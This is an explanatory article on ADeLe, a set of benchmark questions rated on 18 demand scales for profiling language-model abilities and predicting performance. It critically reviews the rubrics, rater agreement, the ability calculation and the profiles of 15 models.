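# ADeLe: rating benchmark questions on general demand scales to explain and predict language model performance

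## What benchmark averages leave out, and what ADeLe adds

ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) is a set of 16,108 test questions for language models and a method for using them. Each question is rated on 18 scales, which cover kinds of thinking, fields of knowledge and a couple of other things that make questions hard. Evaluators can use these ratings to describe what a model can do and to estimate its chance of answering a new question correctly before it tries. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, introduced ADeLe as a preprint in March 2025 and was published in *Nature* in 2026. It responded to a weakness in the usual practice of reporting a model's average score.

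### What an average can and cannot do

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called instances or items, with known answers. Developers run a model on all of them, mark each answer right or wrong, and report the share of right answers as the model's score. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

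Suppose someone picks two AIME problems, one very easy and one very hard. The average supports only one estimate for both, 79.8%, which is surely too low for the easy problem and too high for the hard one. A forecast that gives every question the same probability cannot separate likely successes from likely failures. The average does give a fair idea of how often the model will succeed on further questions from the same mix, and it helps somewhat in choosing between two models.

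A model's average score depends on the mix of questions in the test. Zhou and colleagues give an example with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from Meta. The model correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions in their battery on which no other demand exceeded the demand for knowledge of natural science. Of these questions, 699 were at the top level of difficulty. Adding 500 copies of each of those 699 questions to the test would lower the average to below 40%, even though the model would be the same. For the same reason, a score of 70% on one set of reasoning benchmarks does not necessarily indicate more skill than a score of 50% on another.

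Pooling many benchmarks does not solve this problem. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines a large number of them into one capability scale, but a high score does not show whether a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

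The leading models had also fallen short in an earlier round. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, the predecessors of the two models just named. They led the index at the time, at 166 and 164 respectively. Each model's output met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work, but Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or asked for revisions, if a person had submitted it. The overall index also left out differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* split the index by field and found Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, 167 to 164, although GPT-6 Astra led overall.

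Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and work. Benchmark designers often aim to measure progress over earlier models rather than to compare models with people, they tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the tests. ADeLe does not correct the preference for easily graded tasks, because its own questions come from benchmarks of that kind. Zhou and colleagues accept this, but think that most of the problems in AI evaluation already appear in ordinary benchmark testing, and that evaluators have to solve them there before they can do better in messier settings.

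### Earlier attempts to do better

Psychologists who design tests for people have worked on the same problem for a long time, and one of their main tools is item response theory. It gives every test-taker an ability, θ, and every question a difficulty, b, and places both on one scale. In a common version the probability of a right answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a stands for how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. It climbs towards 1 as ability pulls ahead and sinks towards 0 as it falls behind.

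Statisticians estimate θ and b together from a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question, choosing the values that best fit the recorded answers. The scale has no natural zero, so they usually set zero at the group's average ability. A model's θ therefore depends on which other models are in the table. Zhou and colleagues point out that this does little harm with people, because human populations are fairly stable from one sample to the next. But the population of language models turns over within months. Test makers can link a new scale to an old one through questions that appear in both tests, but the link holds only if those questions keep their relative difficulty for the new models.

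The theory also can't make forecasts for new questions, because it estimates a question's difficulty from test-takers' answers to that question. The linear logistic test model, which Fischer described in 1973, is an exception. It computes difficulty as a weighted sum of the question's features, so it can handle questions that nobody has answered yet. Zhou and colleagues single it out as an inspiration for ADeLe.

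Factor analysis starts from a similar table, usually with whole tests as the columns. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on certain others, the analyst infers a common factor behind those tests and names it. The result again depends on the pool. Zhou and colleagues cite two factor analyses of language models, by Burnell and colleagues (2023) and by Ilić and Gignac (2024). They found different factors, although the studies were only months apart.

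An assessor is a separate predictor trained on a model's past successes and failures. It estimates the model's chance of success on a new instance without running the model. Many assessors work from the text of the question, often using embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that encode the meaning of words. They can forecast results on single instances, which neither an average nor a factor analysis can do. But no one can tell from the few hundred numbers in an embedding why a model would fail, and the patterns an assessor learns may hold only for its training data. For instance, it might learn to associate chemical formulas with failure and then predict failure on an easy question that contains one. Assessors of this kind typically do much worse on benchmarks they were not trained on.

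Features that people choose and understand would help with both complaints. Burden and colleagues (2023) used such features in *Inferring capabilities from task performance with Bayesian triangulation* to produce readable capability profiles for a narrow range of abilities, such as navigation. Their method requires experts to design the cognitive model and rate the test items by hand. ADeLe keeps features that people can read but has a language model rate the items.

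### Where ADeLe comes from

Much of the thinking behind ADeLe goes back to José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and Cambridge and the preprint's corresponding author. In *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2017), he argued for measuring abilities, as psychologists try to do with people, instead of testing particular tasks. In 2019 he and Vold used research on humans, other animals and AI to draw up a list of 14 general capabilities meant to apply to all three. Some standard concepts from human psychology, such as processing speed, reveal little about a computer.

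*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2021) then introduced a rubric for each of the 14 capabilities. The rubrics were applied to tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks to identify which capabilities each task needed. They recorded only whether a task needed a capability, so a primary-school sum and an olympiad problem would get the same rating for quantitative reasoning.

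Zhou and colleagues kept the seven capabilities that make sense for text, dropping others such as auditory processing, and split some of the seven into narrower ones. They also added fields of knowledge and replaced the yes-or-no ratings with levels from 0 to 5+. The preprint has 25 authors, including psychologists as well as computer scientists, and two of them work at Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. According to the project's website, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the project was started by researchers at that University of Cambridge centre, Microsoft Research, and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

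### One process for models, another for tasks

To evaluate a new model, an evaluator runs it on the battery and plots how its success rate changes as the questions become more demanding on each scale. The model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, and the 18 abilities together form its ability profile. The main advantage over item response theory and factor analysis is that the calculation uses no other model's results, so the values do not change when someone releases a new model.

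Profiling a new task doesn't require running the model under study on it. An annotator, OpenAI's GPT-4o in the main study, reads each instance alongside the DeLeAn rubrics, 18 written guides that each describe the levels of one scale, and assigns the instance a level on each scale. Together, these levels make up the task's demand profile. For the battery, the annotator rated every question on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings.

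The evaluator can then compare the two profiles. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with four scales. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given an instance with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because the instance demands level 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. On the other three scales, the model's ability exceeds the demand. The comparison therefore helps both predict and explain the failure. It also suggests that, to succeed, the model would need a higher ability on the second scale or a version of the question that demands less of that ability.

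Zhou and colleagues call this explanation *causal*, which seems a strong word. Their evidence is success rates on existing questions. They did not raise one of a question's demands while holding the others fixed, so a demand that correlates with failure may not cause it. For forecasts, they prefer an assessor to the bare comparison. The assessor learns from one model's results on the battery and takes an instance's demand levels as input instead of its text.

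Because the processes are separate, each model only has to take the battery once, and each task only has to be rated once. An evaluator can then compare any of the models with any of the tasks.

### What is in the battery

To find questions, Zhou and colleagues searched the 2024 proceedings of six major machine learning and language processing conferences for papers with "bench" in the title, and added some benchmarks from other reputable venues. They kept a benchmark only if models of GPT-4's class scored below 75% on it, so that it did not consist mostly of easy questions. Every question needed an objectively right answer that a language model could check automatically, which ruled out tasks with long written answers or several valid ones. Multiple-choice questions needed at least four options. The data had to be public by 26 December 2024 under a licence that allows redistribution, and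 the team excluded benchmarks whose makers reported using AI-generated content.

Nine papers passed, with 20 benchmarks and 63 tasks between them. A random sample of up to 500 instances per task gave 21,996 questions, and several cuts followed:

- GPT-4o rated each question for the accuracy of its official answer, for objectivity and for ambiguity. The team dropped every question with the lowest mark on any of the three, which left 18,462.
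- For a further 0.9% the annotator gave no usable demand levels, in some cases because a moderation filter stepped in. That left 18,291.
- GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both graded GPT-4o's answers to the questions. Where the two graders did not clearly agree, the team removed the question, about 12% of the remainder. That left 16,108.

The quality ratings were rough. For each criterion, a human judge looked at 50 of the lowest-rated questions. The judge agreed with GPT-4o on 68% of them for objectivity and 70% for ambiguity. For the accuracy of official answers, the judge agreed on 32%, disagreed on 6%, and could not tell on the other 62%. GPT-4o is also one of the 15 models whose abilities the study measures, so it was tested on questions it had helped select. The last cut removed questions on which GPT-4o's own answers were hard to grade, so its answers to the remaining questions may be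 easier to grade than those of the other models.

The preprint lists the following contents, here in order of size:

| Source | What the questions are about | Tasks | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional subjects, from law to physics | 14 | 5,431 | 33.7% |
| TimeBench | Dates, durations and the order of events | 10 | 3,102 | 19.3% |
| AGIEval | Admission and civil service exams | 7 | 1,931 | 12.0% |
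| ChemLLMBench | Names, structures and reactions of molecules | 5 | 1,723 | 10.7% |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | 7 | 1,664 | 10.3% |
| TruthQuest | Puzzles about who is lying | 3 | 1,055 | 6.5% |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculations | 7 | 556 | 3.5% |
| SciBench | University-level science problems | 3 | 355 | 2.2% |
| LiveBench | Mathematics, logic, language and data tables | 7 | 291 | 1.8% |

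(The project's website also prints a total of 16,308. Its subtotal for MMLU-Pro is 200 higher than the sum of the 14 tasks under it.)

MMLU-Pro supplies a third of the battery, and questions about time make up nearly a fifth. Tasks with mathematics as their declared subject come from five of the sources and total 2,784 instances, or 17%. The typical question resembles one from a written exam, with self-contained text and a single answer that a grader can check against a key. Only one task, with 34 instances, has spatial reasoning as its stated subject, and none has social understanding. The ban on long answers left little room for tests of writing. The battery has the same gaps as the benchmarks AI researchers use because Zhou and colleagues wanted it to represent them, so that they could also find out what those benchmarks measure.

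## Demand levels: the 18 scales and how questions are rated

Zhou and colleagues wrote one rubric for each of the 18 scales. Eleven scales, which the team calls elemental ("primordial" in the preprint), cover kinds of thinking, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, are extraneous, meaning they make a question harder or easier without changing the thinking or knowledge it needs. A nineteenth variable, unguessability, is also extraneous, but a program calculates it from the number of answer options instead of using a rubric.

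| Group | Scale | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Elemental | Attention and scan | Finding particular elements in a stream of information |
| | Verbal comprehension | Understanding text and other meaningful content |
| | Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words |
| | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming concepts, finding patterns and analogies |
| | Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps with a task from what does not |
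| | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and steering one's own thinking |
| | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge |
| | Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want and feel |
| | Logical reasoning | Applying rules and procedures to premises |
| | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| | Spatio-physical reasoning | Objects in space and how they interact |
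| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, education, business, engineering |
| | Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up from daily life |
| | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science, statistics |
| | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences |
| | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature, philosophy |
| Extraneous | Atypicality | How unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere |
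| | Volume | The logarithm of the time a competent person needs |
| | Unguessability (calculated) | The percentage chance of failing by guessing |

### What the extraneous dimensions control for

The atypicality scale accounts for memorised answers. If a question was in a model's training data, the model may answer it correctly from memory, which makes its reasoning look better than it is. Memorisation is most likely for questions with low atypicality ratings.

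The Volume scale separates long questions from difficult ones. Suppose a test maker combines ten simple additions into one question and marks it correct only if all ten answers are right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of such questions (0.95 to the power of 10), although the arithmetic is no harder.

Unguessability covers the effect of answer options. A question with four options scores 75%, one with ten scores 90%, and a good open-ended question scores 100%. Test makers can therefore change a question's pass rate without changing its content. The definition also mentions obvious cues, but according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the calculation uses the number of choices, so a question with three absurd options and one sensible one would still score 75%.

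### From rubric to rating

Each rubric starts with a general description of the scale. It then describes six levels, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three examples for each. The rubric for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which Zhou and colleagues print in the supplementary information, includes these examples:

- **Level 0:** naming Abraham Lincoln's father.
- **Level 1:** continuing the letter sequence a, c, e, g.
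- **Level 2:** working out what "brolly" means from a single sentence about rain.
- **Level 3:** learning the meaning and grammar of a made-up word from several passages.
- **Level 4:** grasping how groups of stones work in the board game Go, after playing only games like chess.
- **Level 5+:** designing a new electronic instrument from the blueprints of synthesisers, amplifiers and effects pedals.

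Some rubrics contain rules to keep the scales distinct. Technical jargon alone does not raise the level of verbal comprehension, because it counts under knowledge instead. Multiple-choice questions typically get level 1 for verbal expression, however long the options are, because the test-taker only has to pick one.

GPT-4o received one rubric and one question at a time and was told to reason step by step, then give a whole number from 0 to 5. The same question can get very different ratings on different scales. In the Sally-Anne task, a classic psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker has to predict where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for mind modelling, since the answer depends on Sally's false belief, and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. For a puzzle about which conclusions follow from "all A are B,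 some B are C" and similar premises, they suggest level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for mind modelling.

### What a level means

The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. A question is at level *l* if a random sample of 10^*l* people has at least a 95% chance of containing someone who gets it right. (The preprint has "the highest number" for which this holds, but it must mean the lowest, since a larger sample only makes a success more likely.) If each person succeeds with probability p, the condition is

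1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.95, with n = 10^*l*

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large samples. The preprint also has a simpler rule of thumb, by which about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can answer a question at level *l*. The two rules give different success rates:

| Level | Sample size | Success rate by the 95% rule | Success rate by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | – |
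| 1 | 10 | 26% | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.01% |

The rule of thumb came from the knowledge scales. The team thought of levels 1 to 5 on those scales as elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate knowledge, looked at figures on how many people reach each stage, allowed for specialisation, and extended the pattern to the other scales. The discussion of unguessability uses a third version of the rule. It places a ten-option question at level 1, whereas both rules in the table would put the 10% success rate of random guessing at level 2.

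These differences are small compared with the gap between the definition and the rubrics. By the 95% rule, only about a quarter of people could continue the sequence a, c, e, g, and only 3% could guess the meaning of "brolly". Only about one person in 3,300 could pass the Sally-Anne task, yet most children pass it by about age five. The definition must also exclude guessing, because otherwise no four-option question could be above level 2.

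One could object that the levels are not anchored to human success rates, because GPT-4o and the human raters compared questions with descriptions and examples without using data on how many people answer each question correctly. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a follow-up with several of the same researchers. They propose a framework for calibrating questions against the world population, noting that human baselines often come from a narrow group of people.

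### Are the scales absolute?

Zhou and colleagues call the demand scales "absolute" because a question's level does not depend on which models take the test. This distinguishes ADeLe from item response theory. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the propensities of AI systems, also describes the scales as absolute.

Because the levels are defined in terms of people, they depend on which people are meant. Everyday knowledge, for example, includes sports players and local traditions, so a question about cricket should have a lower level in India than in Finland. In the supplementary information, Zhou and colleagues accept that all taxonomies of abilities are "culture-laden", and cite Kroupin and colleagues (2025) on executive function, a psychological concept that may be more valid in some cultures than in others.

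Zhou and colleagues also claim that these are ratio scales. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, and 6 is twice as much as 3. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but ratios are meaningless. The team wants to be able to say that a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3.

Their definition of a level does not support this. Success becomes about ten times rarer with each level, so the scale is logarithmic and its zero is a convention. For example, the 95% rule puts two questions that 3% and 0.03% of people can answer at levels 2 and 4, a ratio of 2. The rule of thumb puts them at about 2.5 and 4.5, a ratio of 1.8. The difference is two levels under both rules, as expected on an interval scale.

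The preprint also justifies the claim by stating that doubling a question's level halves the log-odds of success, which are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. However, in the logistic formula from item response theory, the log-odds are a(θ − b), where a is the slope, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's level, so they fall by the same amount with each added level. For a model with ability 4 and a slope of 1, they are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4, so doubling the level does not halve them.

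The method requires level 4 on one scale to be comparable to level 4 on another, though little of it depends on ratios. Evaluators need this comparability to identify a question's greatest demand, but without data on human success rates, it is an assumption built into the wording of the rubrics.

### Do raters agree?

To check the ratings, the team sampled 50 questions for each scale, 900 in all, with at least three from every level. Five people took part, with three independently rating each question. They then held a consensus meeting based on the Delphi method, a procedure for reaching agreement among experts. They discussed every question on which their ratings differed by two or more levels and settled the rest by majority vote.

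The measure of agreement is an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance of random ratings)

With six equally likely levels, the variance of random ratings is 35/12, or about 2.92. If three raters give a question 3, 3 and 4, the variance is 0.33 and the index is 0.89. If they give it 2, 3 and 5, the variance is 2.33 and the index is 0.20. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good agreement.

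Before the meeting, the human raters averaged 0.83, with a low of 0.70 for social sciences and humanities. The ratings of three language models were then compared with the human consensus:

| Annotator | Average r_WG | Lowest scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | Applied sciences, 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | Formal sciences, 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | Formal sciences, 0.54 |

The GPT-4o figures are in both the preprint and the supplementary information, while the other two sets of figures are only in the supplementary information. (The 18 values listed for Llama-3.1-8B actually average 0.77.) In one passage the preprint calls the 0.86 a Spearman correlation, which measures whether two raters put questions in the same order. This looks like a mistake, because the average and the range, 0.75 to 0.94, are the same ones the Methods section reports for r_WG.

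The distinction matters because r_WG is lenient. If an annotator is one level away from the consensus on every question, the variance for each pair of ratings is 0.5 and the index is 0.83. DeepSeek-V3's average is also 0.83, and GPT-4o's is slightly higher. If the consensus levels are 2, 3 and 4 in equal numbers, an annotator who always answers 3 without reading the questions averages 0.89. This would show up in a rank correlation, because constant ratings contain no information about order.

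Questions at level 0 may inflate the index further, since it is easy to agree that an algebra problem involves no social understanding. The supplementary information has a grid for each scale that counts how often each pair of ratings occurred. For mind modelling, the consensus and GPT-4o both rated 27 of the 50 or so questions at level 0. If those 27 count as perfect agreement, the rest must average only about 0.70 to produce the reported 0.86. For spatio-physical reasoning, both rated 29 questions at level 0, and the same calculation gives about 0.74 for the rest, compared with the reported 0.89. Level 0 questions do not explain all of the high average, because critical thinking and volume both reach 0.91 with hardly any of them.

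The grids also show that most of GPT-4o's ratings are close to the consensus. Some of the larger disagreements are about which scale a subject belongs to. For example, GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied sciences, while the human raters gave it 0. Zhou and colleagues report finding no question that GPT-4o rated two or more levels below the consensus. Their grid for everyday knowledge seems to contain at least two such questions, so the statement may apply only to each question's most demanding scale.

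In another test, the team shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate them again. The new ratings agreed with the old ones at 0.92 on average. Everyday knowledge was the exception, at 0.74, even though the order of the options should not change what a person needs to know.

All five human raters were also authors on the preprint. They knew what the rubrics were meant to capture and settled their differences in discussion, so the study doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way. Zhou and colleagues attributed the initial disagreements to language, cultural differences, tiredness, and questions beyond the raters' expertise. A language model has a similar problem when it rates a question it cannot solve. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching argued in 2023 that researchers need to validate automated annotation against human judgement, and the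 team did so for 900 of its 289,944 ratings.

Agreement between raters is limited evidence that the demand levels are valid. People and models might agree perfectly on how much social understanding a question needs, but the question could still be hard for a model for another reason. Zhou and colleagues say the levels have no ground truth, and they treat accurate predictions of model performance as a second kind of support.

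### Are the 18 scales distinct?

The researchers consider two scales redundant if nobody could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. To check for redundancy, they calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of scales across the battery. Most correlations were low or moderate, so they conclude that questions with very different levels on the two scales in a pair must exist, and that the scales are therefore distinct.

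The reasoning is convincing for weakly correlated pairs of scales, but less so for the two pairs with correlations above 0.8, both of which include the conceptualisation, learning and abstraction scale. That scale correlates strongly with the three metacognition scales (relevant information, critical thinking, and knowns and unknowns) and with logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues reply that even a correlation of 0.8 leaves room for questions at 0 on one scale and high on the other, though they are rare. A better test would be to write such questions and see whether raters separate the two demands. Without that test, it is hard to know whether exam questions that demand abstraction also tend to demand critical thinking, or whether GPT-4o has trouble telling the two apart.

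Atypicality and volume raise a similar doubt because they correlate highly with the other scales, even though they are supposed to capture difficulty unrelated to thinking or knowledge. Long and unusual questions may also tend to be hard in other ways. Or how difficult a question seems overall may influence GPT-4o's rating on every scale. Rating each scale in a separate prompt makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

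The correlations also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Everyday knowledge correlates negatively with quantitative reasoning in this battery, probably because few benchmarks combine the two. A set of questions about household budgets might reverse that. Low correlations show that raters can separate two demands, but not that models have a separate ability for each or that prediction requires all the scales.

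### What the ratings reveal about benchmarks

Once every question has its levels, evaluators can compare what a benchmark demands with what its makers say it measures. Zhou and colleagues check whether benchmarks lack sensitivity or specificity. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions cover only a narrow range of levels on the ability it is meant to test, so it cannot distinguish between models that are all above that range or all below it. It lacks specificity if its questions also make substantial demands on other abilities.

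TimeQA and TempReason, two benchmarks about the timing and order of events, are among the paper's examples of poor sensitivity. TimeQA has low demands throughout and may be too easy. But none of the 18 scales measures reasoning about time, so the ratings can show a narrow range only on related abilities such as logical reasoning. A benchmark could contain both easy and hard questions about time without the difference appearing in its ratings.

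The Civil Service Examination benchmark illustrates poor specificity. Its makers present it as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions make considerable demands on almost every scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression, so a model might fail because it misreads a passage or lacks background knowledge. Some extra demands are unavoidable, since a logic puzzle in words always requires comprehension. They interfere most with measuring logical reasoning when they are near or above the level the tested models can handle.

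Most of the benchmarks have level 0 for mind modelling and for spatio-physical reasoning. Demands on verbal expression are also generally low, as one would expect with so many multiple-choice questions.

In the supplementary information, Zhou and colleagues also apply the rubrics to the dispute over whether language models can reason, rating twelve benchmarks that other researchers had used to argue either side. High scores on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, are often used as evidence of reasoning, but most of its problems are at levels 2 and 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning. The problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which models did badly on when the problems were new, are at levels 4 and 5. The two results are compatible, because models can be good at moderately demanding reasoning and poor at the most demanding kind.

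OlymMATH, another olympiad-style benchmark, has an easy and a hard version. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models scored 61.8% on the easy version and 13.3% on the hard one. The ratings suggest that the hard version demands more reasoning. Its questions are mostly at level 4 for reasoning, compared with level 3 for the easy version, but they are only slightly longer and less familiar.

RIMO, a third olympiad benchmark, has two versions, one of which requires written proofs. Both have similar levels for reasoning, but the proof version demands much more verbal expression and more comprehension, and its marking is stricter. RIMO's makers attributed the lower scores on the proof version to weaker mathematical reasoning, but these other differences could also explain them.

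## Ability: from success rates to a profile of a model

A model's accuracy depends on the mix of questions in the test, but its ability is meant to describe the model alone. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, as long as none of the question's other demands is higher. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should solve about half of the level 4 questions that meet this condition, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

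### The calculation

The evaluator needs the demand levels of every question in the battery and a record of which questions the model answered correctly. For each scale there are four steps:

1. At each level, keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. For level 3 of logical reasoning, these are the questions with level 3 for logical reasoning and at most level 3 for everything else. Zhou and colleagues call this selection a dominant slice.
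2. Work out the model's success rate at each level. Plotted against the level, these rates form the characteristic curve.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the rates, after adding an artificial point with zero success at level 20.
4. Take the area under the fitted curve, starting from level 0, as the ability.

The first step avoids attributing failures to one demand when another caused them. In the preprint's example, three questions are all at level 2 for identifying relevant information. One has no demand above 2, so it stays in the slice. Another reaches level 3 for attention, and a medical calculation reaches level 5 for applied sciences, so both are excluded. A stricter rule that kept only "pure" questions, which make a single demand, would discard most of the battery.

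The fitted curve has the form

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − a)))

where x is the demand level, p is the chance of success, a is the level at which that chance is one half, and k is the steepness. This is the logistic formula of item response theory, drawn for one model across many questions. Each level counts equally in the fit however many questions it has, except that levels with fewer than 100 questions count for less.

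For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural sciences, the slice has 3,785 questions: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The model's ability is 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each level 5 question would lower its accuracy from 62% to below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, so the curve and the ability would not change.

This test is easy to pass because the copies are the same questions. New level 5 questions could have a different success rate, for instance because they also demanded more reasoning, and the measured ability would then change.

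### What can distort an ability

Zhou and colleagues describe ability in the preprint as "invariant to the task distribution". They are more cautious in the supplementary information, where they acknowledge that the slices depend on how the demands correlate in the battery, which may make the estimates less accurate when questions are far from pure.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal sciences but only 1 in natural sciences, and a question demands level 4 of the first and level 3 of the second. The model will probably fail because its natural science ability is too low. But the slicing rule counts the failure against formal sciences and leaves the question out when calculating natural sciences. The rule also treats a question at level 5 on one scale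 and level 2 on the rest like a question at level 5 on all 18, although the second is surely harder. The problem should be worst for models with very uneven abilities.

The artificial point at level 20 is also a concern because it carries half of the total weight in the fit. It affects flatter curves more. If a model succeeds on 95% of questions at level 3 and 80% at level 5, a logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at level 6.8 and is almost zero by level 20, so the extra point changes almost nothing. If the rates are 90% and 85% instead, the curve crosses 50% at level 12.5 and is still at 15% at level 20. The extra point then pulls the curve down, and putting that point at level 15 or 30 would give a different ability. Strong models are the most likely to have such flat curves, because few questions in the battery are hard for them.

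The top level adds to the problem because it means "5 or above", but the calculation treats all its questions as exactly 5. Any ability above 5 is therefore an extrapolation beyond the questions the model answered.

The last step, taking the area, affects weak models most. Zhou and colleagues prefer the area because it cannot be negative and would also work for curves of other shapes. They note that it equals the 50% point when the curve starts near 100%. For the logistic curve, the area is

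ln(1 + e^(ka)) / k

which gives these values:

| Level at which the model succeeds half the time | Area, flat curve (k = 0.5) | Area, k = 1 | Area, steep curve (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| 4.3 | 4.52 | 4.31 | 4.30 |

With k = 1, a strong model's ability is almost exactly its 50% point, but a weak model's is nearly twice its 50% point. The profiles therefore understate the gap between weak and strong models. The project's website, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, defines ability as the 50% point, so recalculating the profiles from that definition gives lower values for weak models. The curve also makes no allowance for guessing, so a model that guesses correctly on a tenth of the hard ten-option questions gets some credit for it.

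Sampling error looks small by comparison. In the supplementary information, most of the 95% confidence intervals for the characteristic curves have an average width across models of less than 0.06, or six percentage points. The narrowest are for applied sciences (0.013 to 0.021), and the widest for social cognition at level 5 (0.174) and spatial reasoning at level 2 (0.171).

Some of these intervals are narrower than the questions at that level could support on their own. Verbal expression has a single question at level 5, but its interval there is 0.138 wide. Volume has 48 questions at level 5, which would give an interval about 0.28 wide at a success rate of one half, but the listed width is 0.054. The widths probably describe the fitted curve, which also uses data from the other levels. If so, they depend on assuming the logistic shape and the point at level 20, which are the less certain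 parts of the method.

### The profiles of 15 models

Zhou and colleagues calculated profiles for 15 models, all released before March 2025. Their overall accuracies on the battery, from the preprint, were:

| Family | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Babbage-002 10%, Davinci-002 16%, GPT-3.5-Turbo 41%, GPT-4o 71%, o1-mini 77%, o1 84% |
| Meta's Llama 3, by number of parameters | 1B 22%, 3B 38%, 11B 46%, 90B 65%, 405B 68% |
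| Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5B 35%, 7B 56%, 14B 70%, 32B 75% |

The distilled models are small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1. Like o1 and o1-mini, they are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

Abilities on the knowledge scales mostly increase with model size and are lower for distilled models, which makes sense if a model needs parameters to store facts. The evidence comes mainly from the Llama and Qwen families, since OpenAI has not published the sizes of its newer models. Size does not ensure good performance by itself. Davinci-002 has 175 billion parameters but is less accurate than the smallest Llama, because its developers never trained it to follow instructions and it often repeats the question instead of answering.

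As expected, reasoning models do better than other models on logical and quantitative reasoning. They also do better on identifying relevant information and on social cognition, two scales on which some of them still succeed fairly often at level 5, while the other models level off at around 4. Spatial reasoning is an exception, on which the smaller distilled models do poorly.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) per answer and the others only 2,000. Zhou and colleagues did tell the other models to think step by step, but some of the reasoning models' gain on hard problems may come from having enough tokens to finish their answers.

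The result for social cognition is the least secure. It rests on only about 300 questions, according to a caveat in the preprint. In the supplementary information, the slice has 343 questions for the OpenAI and Llama models, with 13 at level 5, but 1,237 for the 14B and 32B distilled models. A slice depends only on the ratings, so it should be nearly the same for every model. The distilled models also have slightly fewer questions on the other scales, as they would if more questions had high ratings for social cognition. Their social cognition curves seem to use a different set of ratings, so they can't safely be compared with those of the other models.

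Zhou and colleagues also find diminishing returns to size. On nearly every scale, ability rises only a little from the second-largest to the largest model in the Llama and Qwen families. The last increases in size are smaller than some earlier ones, but this does not explain the whole slowdown. Llama gained about 6 percentage points of accuracy per doubling in size from 11B to 90B, but less than 2 from 90B to 405B. However, the 405B model belongs to an earlier release (3.1 instead of 3.2), so the last two models differ in more than size.

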